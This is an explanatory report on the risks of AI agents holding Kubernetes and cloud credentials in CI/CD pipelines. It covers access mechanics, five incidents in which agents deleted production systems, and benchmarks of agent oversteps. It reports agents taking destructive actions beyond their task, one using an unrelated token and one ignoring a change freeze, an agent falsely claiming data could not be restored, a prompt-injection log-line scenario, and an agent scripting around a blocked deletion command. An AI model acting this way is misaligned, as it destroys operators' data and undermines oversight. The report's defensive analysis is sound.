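# AI agents with Kubernetes credentials: safety and reliability in CI/CD pipelines

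## Clusters, credentials and agents in pipelines

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running software on a cluster, a group of machines that it manages as one. Many companies install new versions of their software on such clusters through CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipelines, which are automated jobs that build, test and release code. Some companies now add an AI agent to the pipeline. The agent is a language model that chooses and runs tool calls in a loop until it judges its task done. When a release fails, the agent looks for the cause in the logs and sometimes repairs the service itself. According to *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), operations teams are only beginning to delegate this kind of work.

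An agent needs credentials to act on a cluster, and the cluster will generally carry out any request those credentials permit, whether or not the task requires it. The damage an agent can do therefore depends on ordinary Kubernetes mechanisms as well as on the model.

### What a cluster contains

Kubernetes represents a cluster as a set of objects. The Kubernetes documentation calls an object a "record of intent". Someone states in it what should exist, and programs called controllers continually work to make the cluster match. A one-line edit to an object can replace every running copy of a service.

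A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs. It consists of one or more containers (packaged programs) that share storage and a network address. The official Kubernetes documentation page *Pods* describes pods as "relatively ephemeral, disposable entities". If a machine fails, a controller creates replacement pods on a healthy one, so losing one of several pods is usually a minor event.

A Deployment manages the pods of one application, usually one that keeps no data of its own. It records how many copies should run and contains a pod template, which Kubernetes uses to create each copy. The template names the container image, the packaged version of the program. Kubernetes' *Deployments* explains that changing the template triggers a rollout, in which new pods replace the old ones, but changing the number of copies does not. Deleting a Deployment also deletes its pods by default, which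 takes the service down.

Namespaces divide a cluster into named parts, and administrators can limit an identity's permissions to one of them. Most objects, including Pods and Deployments, belong to a namespace, but Kubernetes' *Namespaces* lists nodes (the cluster's machines) and persistent volumes as exceptions.

A persistent volume is storage that outlives the pods that use it, such as a disk with a database on it. The volume doesn't belong to a namespace, but the claim that a pod uses to reach it does. Volumes that the cluster creates on demand have the reclaim policy "Delete" unless an administrator chooses otherwise. Under that policy, according to Kubernetes' *Persistent Volumes*, deletion removes the underlying storage along with the Kubernetes object. Kubernetes waits until no pod is using the claim, but someone with permission to delete pods and claims in a single namespace can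 still destroy data on a volume outside it.

Kubernetes' *Secrets* defines a Secret as an object that holds a small amount of confidential information, such as a password or access token, that would otherwise sit in the application's code or its pod template. Anyone with permission to list Secrets can read their contents as well as their names. Permission to create pods or Deployments in the same namespace gives much the same access, though less obviously, because a new pod can mount any Secret there. The pod can also run under any of the namespace's service accounts, which are identities for programs. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* concludes that boundaries within a namespace "should be considered weak".

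### What a kubeconfig passes on

Engineers usually send requests to a cluster with kubectl, the Kubernetes command-line tool. kubectl reads where to send them and which identity to use from a file called a kubeconfig. The sample file in Kubernetes' *Configure Access to Multiple Clusters* lists each cluster's network address and each user's credentials, such as a certificate and key or a password. It also lists contexts, which are named combinations of a cluster, a user and a namespace. With the context "dev-frontend", for example, kubectl uses the "developer" user's credentials in the "frontend" namespace of the development cluster.

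The namespace in a context is only a default. Adding `--namespace` to a command points it at another namespace, and choosing another context can point it at another cluster. The holder's actual limits are the permissions that each cluster gives to the user in the file. Most clusters define these through RBAC (role-based access control), rules for which identity may use which verb, such as get, patch or delete, on which kind of object.

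Copying the file to an agent gives it all of those permissions, on every cluster the file covers. The API server, the component that receives every request to read or change the cluster, identifies the sender from the request itself. It cannot distinguish an engineer from an agent that presents the engineer's certificate, and its logs will show the same username for both. Some kubeconfigs hold only a pointer to a certificate file or a separate login program, and a copy of one of these is useless without that file or program.

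Access can be difficult to revoke. Members of the built-in `system:masters` group bypass RBAC altogether, so removing their role assignments does not restrict their access. *Organizing Access Using kubeconfig Files*, written for users of Gardener, a system that manages Kubernetes clusters, warns that owners cannot revoke a cluster's initial kubeconfig after a leak and advises them to create a separate file for each user.

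An agent can also end up with an engineer's access without anyone deciding to grant it. By default, kubectl looks for a file named `config` in the `.kube` folder of the home directory, according to Kubernetes' *Organizing Cluster Access Using kubeconfig Files*. An agent that an engineer starts in a terminal will normally use that file. `kubectl auth whoami` shows which identity a session has and is worth running before an agent's first task. It is safer to give the agent its own service account, with permissions written for its job.

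### One request, from command to new pods

Suppose a service called checkout runs as four pods in a namespace called shop, and someone enters `kubectl rollout restart deployment/checkout --namespace shop`. The command restarts the pods indirectly, by editing the Deployment. The Kubernetes guide to API access describes the stages that such a request passes through.

1. kubectl reads the address and credentials from the kubeconfig, opens an encrypted connection and asks the API server to patch the Deployment. The patch writes the current time into the pod template, in a field called `restartedAt`, as Kubernetes' *Well-Known Labels, Annotations and Taints* describes.
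2. The API server authenticates the request. It tries each of its configured methods in turn until one of them accepts the credentials and supplies a username. If none does, it answers with error 401.
3. It then authorizes the request, which in a cluster with RBAC means looking for a rule that lets this user patch Deployments in shop. A cluster can have several authorization systems, and approval from any one of them is enough. If all refuse, the answer is error 403.
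4. Next comes admission. Here the API server can examine the content of the change, and administrators can write admission policies that reject a permitted write because of what it contains. A single rejection ends the request.
5. The API server checks that the object is valid and stores it.
6. The Deployment controller sees that the template has changed. It creates a new ReplicaSet (an object that keeps a set number of pods running from one version of the template), scales it up in steps and scales the old one down. By default it keeps at least 75% of the desired pods available and creates at most 125%, so checkout has between three and five pods during the restart, leaving aside old ones that are still shutting down.

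These mechanics make it hard to let an agent restart a service and do nothing else. Restarting a service means patching its Deployment, but so does installing a different image or adding a line that mounts a Secret. RBAC cannot allow the restart and forbid the other changes because, as Podala Narasimha points out, it cannot express rules about an object's content. Enforcing that distinction requires admission policies, or a program in front of the API server that offers only a restart.

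Admission control does not act on read requests, so if RBAC lets an agent read a Secret, no admission policy will stop it.

An agent can also misread a successful reply, which means only that the API server has stored the new record. The pods may still fail to start, so an agent that reports "restarted" based on the reply alone hasn't confirmed the restart.

A rollback works in much the same way. The command `kubectl rollout undo` restores an earlier pod template, and the controller replaces the pods to match. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the command restores only the template. A change to the number of copies stays in place, and so does anything the newer version wrote to a database.

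### How an agent chooses its commands

After receiving a goal, an agent's model selects a tool and its arguments, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it determines that the goal is met. Each result goes into the model's context (the text it works from), so anything a tool returns can affect the agent's later actions. Some agents also keep notes between sessions. Podala Narasimha observes that one misleading text can therefore keep influencing these agents long after the task in which they read it.

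The simplest way to connect an agent to a cluster is to give it a shell with kubectl and a kubeconfig. The agent can then run any command the credentials permit, and it can usually read the credentials too. The alternative is a tool server, a program that holds the credentials and offers the agent a fixed list of operations, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for how agents discover and call tools. The agent can then request an operation, such as restarting the checkout service, without handling a token. How much this helps depends on the list, because an operation that runs any kubectl command gives the agent as much control over the cluster as a shell would.

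*KubeIntellect* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini, 2025) presents a system that can read, change and delete Kubernetes objects, run commands inside containers, and manage access rights. When no existing tool fits a request, the system writes a new one in Python, tests it in an isolated environment and adds it to its collection. With this design, reviewers cannot list in advance the tools the agent will have, let alone the commands it will run.

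A conventional deployment script may hold the same credentials and also run unattended, but its commands are written down. Colleagues can read them before the first run, and every later run will follow the same logic. An agent's behaviour depends on the model, the prompt and all the text that enters its context during the task, so someone who has reviewed the prompt still does not know what the agent will do if the logs contain something unusual.

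An engineer at a terminal also improvises, but sees each command before running it, sees the result, and knows not to treat text in a log file as an instruction. An engineer supervising an agent in that terminal can refuse a command that looks wrong.

That chance disappears in a hosted pipeline, where jobs run on a provider's machines. In GitHub Actions, for instance, an event such as a merged code change starts a job on a temporary virtual machine, which runs the steps listed in a file in the repository. A job needs a credential to reach a cluster, and a common shortcut is to store a whole kubeconfig in the provider's settings for the provider to pass to the job. KubeIntellect pauses to question its user when a request is ambiguous, but an unattended pipeline has no user to answer. Nobody watches the individual commands, and nobody may see what the agent did until someone opens the job's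 log the next day.

### A pipeline agent for checkout

For example, a retailer might release checkout through a hosted pipeline. The pipeline installs the new version in shop and waits for the rollout to finish. If this takes more than ten minutes, the release job fails and triggers a second job that runs an agent. The agent's task is to find out why the release failed and, if it can, get checkout working again.

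To do so, it reads the log of the failed job and the code change behind the release. From the cluster it reads the Deployment and its rollout history, the pods, recent events (short notices from Kubernetes, for example that a container keeps crashing) and the containers' own logs. The only changes it may make are restarting checkout and rolling it back to the previous version. It should not scale or delete anything, read Secrets or touch other services. If neither change fits the diagnosis, it should write up its findings and stop.

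Even choosing between a rollback and a restart takes some judgment. The Kubernetes documentation describes a failed release in which someone typed the image version as 1.161 instead of 1.16.1. The new pod cannot fetch the nonexistent image, so the controller halts the rollout, and three old pods keep running. Rolling back fixes this, but restarting does not, because the replacement pods come from the same faulty template. A restart is the better choice when the version is sound but its pods are stuck, say because they did not reconnect after a database outage. In that case, a rollback would remove a good release and leave the cause unexplained.

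Podala Narasimha describes how a proposed design would handle an almost identical incident. An alert reports errors in a service that is also called checkout, the agent reads a summary of the logs and proposes a restart, and a gateway between the agent and its tools holds the call. The request goes to the API server only after an on-call engineer approves that exact restart, and the API server then applies its own checks. The retailer's pipeline has no engineer at that point, so a restart that an engineer would have rejected goes ahead unless something else stops it.

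### Error, manipulation and theft

Agents have already damaged live infrastructure with no attacker involved. An agent can misread a log, confuse two services with similar names, or commit an overstep, meaning an action on the wrong object or one broader than the task required. In one of Podala Narasimha's scenarios, an agent keeps restarting a Deployment when the real problem is a failing database, and each restart makes the outage worse. Podala Narasimha considers such runaway loops the most likely harm in practice because they need no adversary. The argument is reasonable, but the paper offers no measurements to support it.

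Outsiders can also steer the agent through prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where the agent will read it and the agent follows it as an instruction. In another of Podala Narasimha's scenarios, an attacker writes a log line instructing any agent that reads it to free capacity by scaling checkout to zero. The attacker doesn't need a cluster password, only a place to write, which at the retailer could be a code comment or an error message that repeats what a customer typed into a form. Tool descriptions can also contain such text, since the model reads them to decide which tool to call.

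Someone could also steal the credentials by copying the kubeconfig out of the pipeline. The thief could then call the API server without going through the agent, so the agent's prompt and tool list don't restrict those requests. RBAC and admission policies still apply, because the API server enforces them on every request they cover. A token that expires within the hour also limits how long the thief can use it.

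A defence against one of these dangers may do little about another. An instruction in the prompt never to delete anything will prevent some honest mistakes, but it is weak protection against injected text, which the model may follow instead, and no protection against credential theft. A tool server that lets the agent only restart or roll back checkout protects better against both mistakes and injection, and it helps against theft as long as the thief can't get the server's own credentials. Narrow cluster permissions limit the damage in all three cases, but an agent that is allowed to restart checkout can still do so needlessly or at the worst possible moment.

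## Incidents in which agents damaged live infrastructure

Five reports published between July 2025 and June 2026 describe AI agents that deleted systems people were using. No attacker was involved in these incidents. Each agent was working for its owner and had access that allowed the deletion. Only one used kubectl, but a pipeline agent for checkout could repeat most of the mistakes.

### HelixML's CI system

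HelixML sells software for running AI agents. Of the five accounts, its founder's *An AI Agent Deleted Our CI System* (2026) describes the case closest to a pipeline agent with a kubeconfig. While waiting for a flight to take off, the founder gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, kubectl access to the company's production cluster. By the time the plane's internet came on after takeoff, the agent had deleted Drone, the program that ran the company's CI jobs.

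The founder doesn't say what the task was or which command the agent ran, only that it was trying to help and made a bad judgement. It may have mistaken Drone for something else or decided that Drone needed reinstalling. Either way, the credential allowed the deletion, and nobody was in a position to stop it.

Recovery took half the flight. The founder rebuilt Drone over a connection too slow to load web pages, while colleagues sent the necessary secrets by WhatsApp. Credentials sent by chat should be replaced afterwards, which adds to the work. The founder mentions no lost data. Drone's storage volume may have survived the deletion, since the post describes it as years old and it was still in use some time later.

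Kubernetes RBAC treats patch and delete as separate verbs, so the API server would have refused the deletion if the agent had used a service account without the delete verb. HelixML blames kubectl itself, mistakenly arguing that an agent able to patch can also delete because both actions use the same credential. An agent without delete permission could still do harm by patching a Deployment to scale it to zero, but someone can reverse that with one command, whereas rebuilding Drone took hours.

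The founder has since switched to having agents propose changes as pull requests, which a person merges. The post also promotes a HelixML product built around that arrangement, so the founder's conclusion about kubectl warrants more caution than the admission that the deletion happened.

Michael Forrester reports another wrecked cluster in *The Day Claude Code Deleted My Cluster*, the abstract of a conference talk. According to the abstract, Forrester gave Claude Code full access to a pipeline, stepped away for 30 seconds, and returned to find the Kubernetes cluster wrecked. Further troubleshooting then wrecked almost every network card in a set of Linux machines. The abstract does not state whether the cluster was in production or how the agent reached it. It has too little detail to count as a sixth case, but it suggests that an agent's attempts at repair can spread the damage.

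### PocketOS and the token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and vehicles. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026), by its founder, Jer Crane, describes how an agent deleted the company's production database. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and ran Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, to fix the problem without asking first.

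Nobody had given the agent a credential for this, so it looked for one and found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains, but Railway accepted it for every operation in its API. The agent sent a single request to delete the volume, which held the production database, and Railway deleted it immediately. The backups that PocketOS could see in its account disappeared too. Crane says the whole deletion took nine seconds.

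When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A language model composes such explanations after the event, so this is weak evidence of what led to the command. The agent also quoted a rule that forbade destructive git commands, such as a force push, unless the user asked for them. A call to a hosting provider's API is not a git command, so the agent could delete a database without breaking the rule as written. Crane concludes that system prompts are only advice and that enforcement has to come from the API and its tokens.

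Crane's post places the deletion on the afternoon of Friday, April 24, 2026, and the AI Incident Database gives the same date. But *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), from ABC News, puts it on Saturday, April 25, the day Crane published the post.

The accounts also differ on how much data PocketOS lost, mainly because Crane wrote before the recovery. About 30 hours after the deletion, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. Its customers, car rental companies, had no record of newer reservations and could not match people arriving to collect cars to a booking. Crane spent that Saturday helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. On Sunday, according to Leib, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the restoration took no more than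 about 30 minutes once Cooper had stepped in. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026), states that the customer is back "with all their data". Crane confirmed only that Railway had "recovered the data", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). PocketOS therefore lost about two days of normal operation and, by Railway's account, no data. Crane reports alerting Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion but still having no answer from Railway more than 30 hours later on whether recovery was possible.

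Crane and Railway disagree about how narrowly Railway tokens can be restricted. Crane writes that nobody can restrict them by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and within a project to one environment. The token in question covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process made this the easiest choice. Abdelwahab is right that tokens can be restricted by environment, but none of these tokens can be limited to changing domains. Railway offers finer permissions only through OAuth, a login method meant for third-party apps. A narrower token for the production project might therefore still have been able to delete the database.

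A delay before permanent deletion would have saved PocketOS's volume. Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours before destroying them, but the older API endpoint that the agent called did not. Railway has since added the same delay to that endpoint. PocketOS could also have prevented the deletion by keeping production tokens off any machine that runs a staging agent.

The retailer's pipeline could have the same weakness. The job that installs new versions of checkout needs a more powerful credential than the agent does. If the agent's job can also read that credential, limits on the agent's own service account will not contain the agent.

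### DataTalks.Club and the swapped state file

Alexey Grigorev, who founded the free online course provider DataTalks.Club, saw that an AI agent was about to run a destructive command and let it. On February 26, 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a second project's website to Amazon Web Services (AWS). The agent worked through Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a set of configuration files. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list.

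To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev had put the new website in the same Terraform project as the course platform. The agent had advised against it. Grigorev described what followed on the blog alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), and later in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

1. Grigorev was on a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore found an empty list and planned about a hundred new resources, where Grigorev expected five or six. The agent was running in a mode that skips permission prompts, so it had already created some of them when Grigorev stopped it.
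2. Grigorev told the agent to delete only these duplicates and to leave production alone. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new laptop and pointed the agent to it, so that it could compare the two sets of resources.
3. The agent unpacked the folder where it was working, and the old state file replaced the new one. Terraform's list now contained the production platform. Grigorev did not notice.
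4. The agent had trouble removing the duplicates individually and suggested `terraform destroy` as the simpler way. This seemed reasonable to Grigorev, who had no idea that the list had changed.

The command deleted the course platform's database and its automatic snapshots, along with the platform's network, servers and load balancers. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, with 1,943,200 rows in one table.

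Grigorev needed AWS's help to recover the deleted data. Opening a technical support ticket required an upgrade that added about 10% to the AWS bill. Support staff then found a snapshot that did not appear in Grigorev's account, and AWS used it to restore the data 24 hours after the deletion.

Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to an error in setting up the new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish live systems from disposable ones. But the missing state file explains only the duplicates. The database was safe until the file was restored during the cleanup.

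Approval failed as a safeguard because `terraform destroy` doesn't specify what it will delete. An hour earlier, the same command would have removed only duplicates. A kubectl command without a specified context is similarly ambiguous because it runs against whichever cluster the kubeconfig currently selects. To judge such a command, a reviewer needs to see which objects it will affect. Terraform can list them in a plan beforehand, and Grigorev now reads every plan and runs destructive commands personally.

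Grigorev has also turned on deletion protection for the database, both in Terraform and at AWS. Either setting would probably have prevented the deletion that night, because the agent wasn't trying to get around any safeguards. But an agent with the same AWS permissions could turn the protection off first. In the Rootly interview, Grigorev mentions a post about another coding agent that was blocked from running the deletion command `rm -rf` and wrote a Python script to do the same thing. The story is second-hand, but it illustrates why Grigorev thinks an agent should have no way to reach production. Grigorev still kept both projects in one AWS account because full separation seemed like too much overhead for one person.

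### Replit and the ignored freeze

The oldest of the five cases dates from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application on Replit, whose agent writes and hosts programs for users. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. According to his posts on X, the agent ignored the freeze and deleted the production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent could access that database because Replit did not yet separate development data from production data.

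The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. An agent's statement that data is gone is therefore worth checking before rebuilding the data by hand.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the platform would automatically separate development and production databases. The freeze was only text in the agent's context, much like the rules at PocketOS. With separate databases, the agent could have ignored the freeze without touching live data.

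### Kiro and Amazon's reply

The fifth case is a 13-hour interruption to one AWS system in mid-December 2025. Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported it in the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, citing unnamed employees. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes. Four people familiar with the matter said the agent had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". According to GeekWire, a senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without human intervention, and that the result was "entirely foreseeable".

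In a public statement, Amazon blamed "user error". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. It traced the interruption to a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argued that any other tool, or an engineer working by hand, could have caused the same problem. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon also said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorization by default.

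The two accounts are compatible, since a misconfigured role explains why AWS carried out the deletion and the employees' account explains why the agent requested it. In its statement, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. An engineer with the same role could also have deleted it, but might have hesitated to delete a live system in order to repair it. Besides correcting the role, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access, which The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports was not a requirement before. Either a narrower role or a second engineer's review could have stopped the deletion.

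Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts, since Amazon sells Kiro and some of its employees had doubts about the company's push for AI coding tools. Amazon and the newspaper also disagree about which part of the company a second outage affected. Amazon called the newspaper's claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

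### Causes compared

HelixML is the only one of the five cases in which the agent is known to have used kubectl. The PocketOS agent called a hosting provider's API, the DataTalks.Club agent ran Terraform, and the Replit agent worked inside Replit's own platform. Neither Amazon nor the newspaper's sources have said how Kiro reached the environment it deleted. The other four cases are still useful for judging a Kubernetes setup because they show agents using more access than the task required, but they don't show how well agents handle kubectl.

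Most of the accounts also come from only one party. Almost everything known about the HelixML and DataTalks.Club incidents comes from their founders, one of whom had a product to promote. In the PocketOS incident, Railway corrected the founder's account on important points, including the final loss. The other accounts might change in the same way if a second party described the incidents.

These cases also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents worked on live systems over the same period without doing damage. People write about deleted databases but rarely about uneventful restarts, while companies have reasons not to disclose their own accidents. Estimates of how often agents make mistakes therefore have to come from tests.

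At PocketOS, DataTalks.Club and AWS, agents with a repair or tidying task mistakenly chose deletion as a step towards finishing it. Abdelwahab observes, without giving figures, that people who notice a mistake tend to stop and ask for help, while agents tend to keep going and sometimes make things worse. The retailer's agent starts work only after a release has failed, when deleting and recreating checkout might well look like a repair.

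| Case | Access the agent had | Immediate cause | Recovery | Control that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelixML, reported June 2026 | kubectl access to production, including deletion | Agent's misjudgement; task and command unknown | Founder rebuilt the CI system during a flight | Role without the delete verb |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Account-wide token from an unrelated file | Agent deleted a volume to fix a credential mismatch in staging | Railway restored the data after about two days | No production token within reach, or delayed deletion in the API |
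| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Owner's AWS permissions, used through Terraform | Production state file replaced the temporary one; owner let `terraform destroy` run | AWS restored a hidden snapshot after 24 hours | Separate Terraform projects, or deletion protection on the database |
| Replit, July 2025 | Production database, open to the development agent | Agent ignored a freeze on changes | Rollback restored the data | Separate development database |
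| Kiro at AWS, December 2025 | Engineer's role with excess permissions | Agent chose to delete and recreate an environment, according to employees | Interruption ended after 13 hours | Narrower role, or review by a second engineer |

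## How often agents act wrongly on clusters in tests

Researchers can calculate an agent's error rate in a test because they know how many tasks it attempted and what it should have changed. Seven benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) from 2026 cover agents or models that diagnose or repair running systems. They define errors differently, and their error rates range from 0.16% of commands to about two thirds of runs. None of them tests an agent that can only restart or roll back one service. The retailer can use them to learn which errors to expect, but not to predict how often its own checkout agent will make them.

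### Vague instructions

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested what agents do when an instruction leaves something out. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, contains 69 families of routine operations tasks. Several resemble the checkout agent's work, such as restarting a development Deployment or rolling back a staging release. Each family has one fully explicit instruction and 31 variants of it, which makes 2,208 prompts. The variants differ in three ways:

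- The instruction states the intended action more or less clearly (four levels).
- It identifies the target more or less exactly (four levels), from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- A mistake would either stay within a contained system or affect a shared or production one (two levels).

The system, the tools and the correct action stay the same throughout a family, so differences in behaviour come from the wording. The agents ran without confirmation prompts, as they would in a pipeline. After each run, a script compared the system with its state beforehand. It recorded a safe success if the agent had made only the intended change, and an overstep if the agent had made any other change.

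| Agent program and model | Acted | Safe success, all runs | Overstep, all runs | Overstep, runs with action | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
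| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

The boundary-crossing rate in the paper's abstract, 55.8–67.8%, covers only runs in which the agent changed something. Across all runs, including those where the agent asked, refused or simply stopped, the rate is 27.0–46.3%. The higher range estimates how likely an agent's change is to be wrong, and the lower range estimates how often a vague task leads to a wrong change.

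DeepSeek-v4 had both the most safe successes and the most oversteps because it acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked. It would have ranked first on a test that counted only completed tasks.

Agents did worst when the instruction was vague about the target. When it gave a unique name, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe successes. With the vaguest references, only 8.6% were, and the agent touched a wrong object in 75.1%. It usually picked a plausible candidate from what it could see and acted on it. Vagueness about the action mattered less, lowering safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4%. Naming the target exactly helps, but the agent still overstepped in about a third of the runs in which it was given an exact name and acted.

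Higher stakes barely changed how often the agents acted or how accurate their actions were. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% of runs on shared or production systems. A warning that a system is in production is therefore unlikely to make agents like these more careful. The test compared only two levels of stakes, so a stronger warning might work better.

When agents stopped, they usually asked a question or ended with a plan or a dry run, and rarely refused outright. Codex-5.1-mini asked questions about three times as often in Codex, OpenAI's own agent program, as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex makes asking easier. The checkout job should stop and notify someone if the agent asks a question.

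Results also varied with the kind of system. The agents acted too broadly in 16.0% of runs on release pipelines, 59.8% on deployments and traffic, and 77.2% on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. The paper's formula divides by all runs, including those without an action. On release pipelines, safe successes and over-broad actions together account for about half of the runs, so the rest could include runs without an action. On deployments and traffic, safe successes made up 16.6% of all runs, so the agents acted too broadly in at least 78% of the runs with an action. The paper's explanation is that changes to routing, quotas or alerts affect more than the object named in the request. The 77.2% is approximate because the paper lists seven task families for that group in one place and three in another.

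These rates probably overstate the risk for a well-specified task with a current model. Three quarters of the prompts are deliberately imprecise about the target. Two of the three models are small, and none is among the strongest now available. The tests also used a simulated kubectl, although it reproduces the real tool's options, output and error codes. For checkout, the prompt can name the Deployment and the namespace, but the agent will still see other services in the logs and may decide that one of them is the real problem.

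### From a correct diagnosis to a working repair

An agent can also identify the fault correctly and then choose the wrong repair. Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, measured the choice of repair separately. They caused 302 incidents in Online Boutique, a demonstration web shop that runs on Kubernetes, recorded the logs, events and metrics, and defined the valid repairs for each incident. Language models then had to name the faulty service, the type of fault and a repair.

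When the prompt included retrieved material, the models named the right service in 91.4–99.7% of incidents but proposed a valid repair in only 36.8–60.3%. Even when they got both the service and the fault type right, they chose an invalid repair 39.5–62.0% of the time. A common mistake was to restart a service that could not look up another service's address, even though a restart leaves the faulty lookup rule in place. The checkout agent could easily make the same mistake.

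Some invalid repairs in this benchmark merely lacked a required detail, such as which traffic rule to restore, and would probably have failed without doing damage. The researchers also tested a fixed table that assigns one repair to each fault type. Given the correct service and fault type, the table produced valid repairs 59.9% of the time, about as often as the best language model did after a correct diagnosis. The detailed evidence the models had read therefore helped them little in choosing a repair.

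Agents do better on a live cluster, where they can see that a repair has failed and try again. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) gave agents kubectl access to Kubernetes applications with 90 different problems, mostly single faults. They tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and Stratus, a research agent built for repairs, with Sonnet 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. Without added disturbances, the agents repaired the system in 40.4–78.5% of runs, diagnosed the problem correctly in 40.4–72.6%, and did both in 27.4–60.7%.

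A correct diagnosis led to a successful repair in 68–89% of cases, depending on the agent and on whether there were disturbances. After a wrong diagnosis, agents still repaired the system in 22–62% of cases, often by matching a familiar symptom to a familiar remedy. But each failed attempt changes a live system. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.9 after a correct one. Stratus can undo one attempt before making the next, which an agent with plain kubectl may not do. SREGym's score depends on whether the system ends up healthy and doesn't penalize failed attempts.

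The agents tended to settle on the first plausible abnormality. In one problem, a front-end service lacked an environment variable it needed to send requests, but neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected that service. Stratus blamed another Deployment's low memory limit, and Claude Code blamed the tracing software. In another problem, someone had set a wrong database password. One agent noted the password command several times as a possible cause but still chose the memory explanation. When the researchers added brief, unrelated disturbances, such as a pod restarting elsewhere, every agent diagnosed fewer problems correctly.

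Unfamiliar faults were also much harder. Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of the problems taken from earlier benchmarks, but 28.2% of the 13 problems of kinds those benchmarks lacked, such as disk errors.

SREGym also shows which commands agents run when they can choose freely. Claude Code and Codex typically ran about 19 to 24 read-only kubectl commands before changing anything. Their most common change was a `kubectl rollout` command, usually a restart. Deletions made up 5–11% of the changing commands across all the agents. The paper doesn't report how many of these deletions were appropriate.

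ITBench-AA, a test run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026), scores agents only on diagnosing Kubernetes incidents and deducts points for naming causes that did not contribute. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score in May 2026, at 47%. Longer investigations did not necessarily produce better scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored about 46%. A long list of suspected causes is a particular problem for an agent that also makes repairs, because it may act on each of them.

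### Several faults at once

In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested agents in continuous operation, whereas each SREGym run starts with a new problem that the agent is told to solve. They introduced about 60 faults into a live application over an hour, at an increasing rate. On average about six were active at once, with a peak of ten or eleven. The test program started the agent every two minutes with the accumulated alerts and its own notes. The agent had to work out which alerts belonged together and whether anything needed repair.

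The researchers compared ten methods on three applications. Nine used a language model, either Kimi K2.5 or GPT-5.6 Luna, and the tenth was a fixed table of responses to alerts. The table repaired the most faults, 2.4%, and the best language-model method repaired 2.3%. Many methods grouped alerts well, and some often found the responsible component, but only one method ever succeeded at grouping, locating and repair on the same fault. It did so for three faults.

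The time limit partly explains the gap between these results and SREGym's. Each fault lasted between four and twelve minutes, then the test program removed it and no longer credited a repair. SREGym's agents took 6 to 22 minutes on average, counting runs that timed out, so many of their successful repairs would have come too late in this test. One agent using Kimi K2.5 repaired 0.6% of the faults in the full test, 18% in shorter runs with ten faults and 50% in shorter runs with five. The faults in the shorter runs stayed in place until the run ended, and other conditions differed too, so the number of faults may not explain the whole difference.

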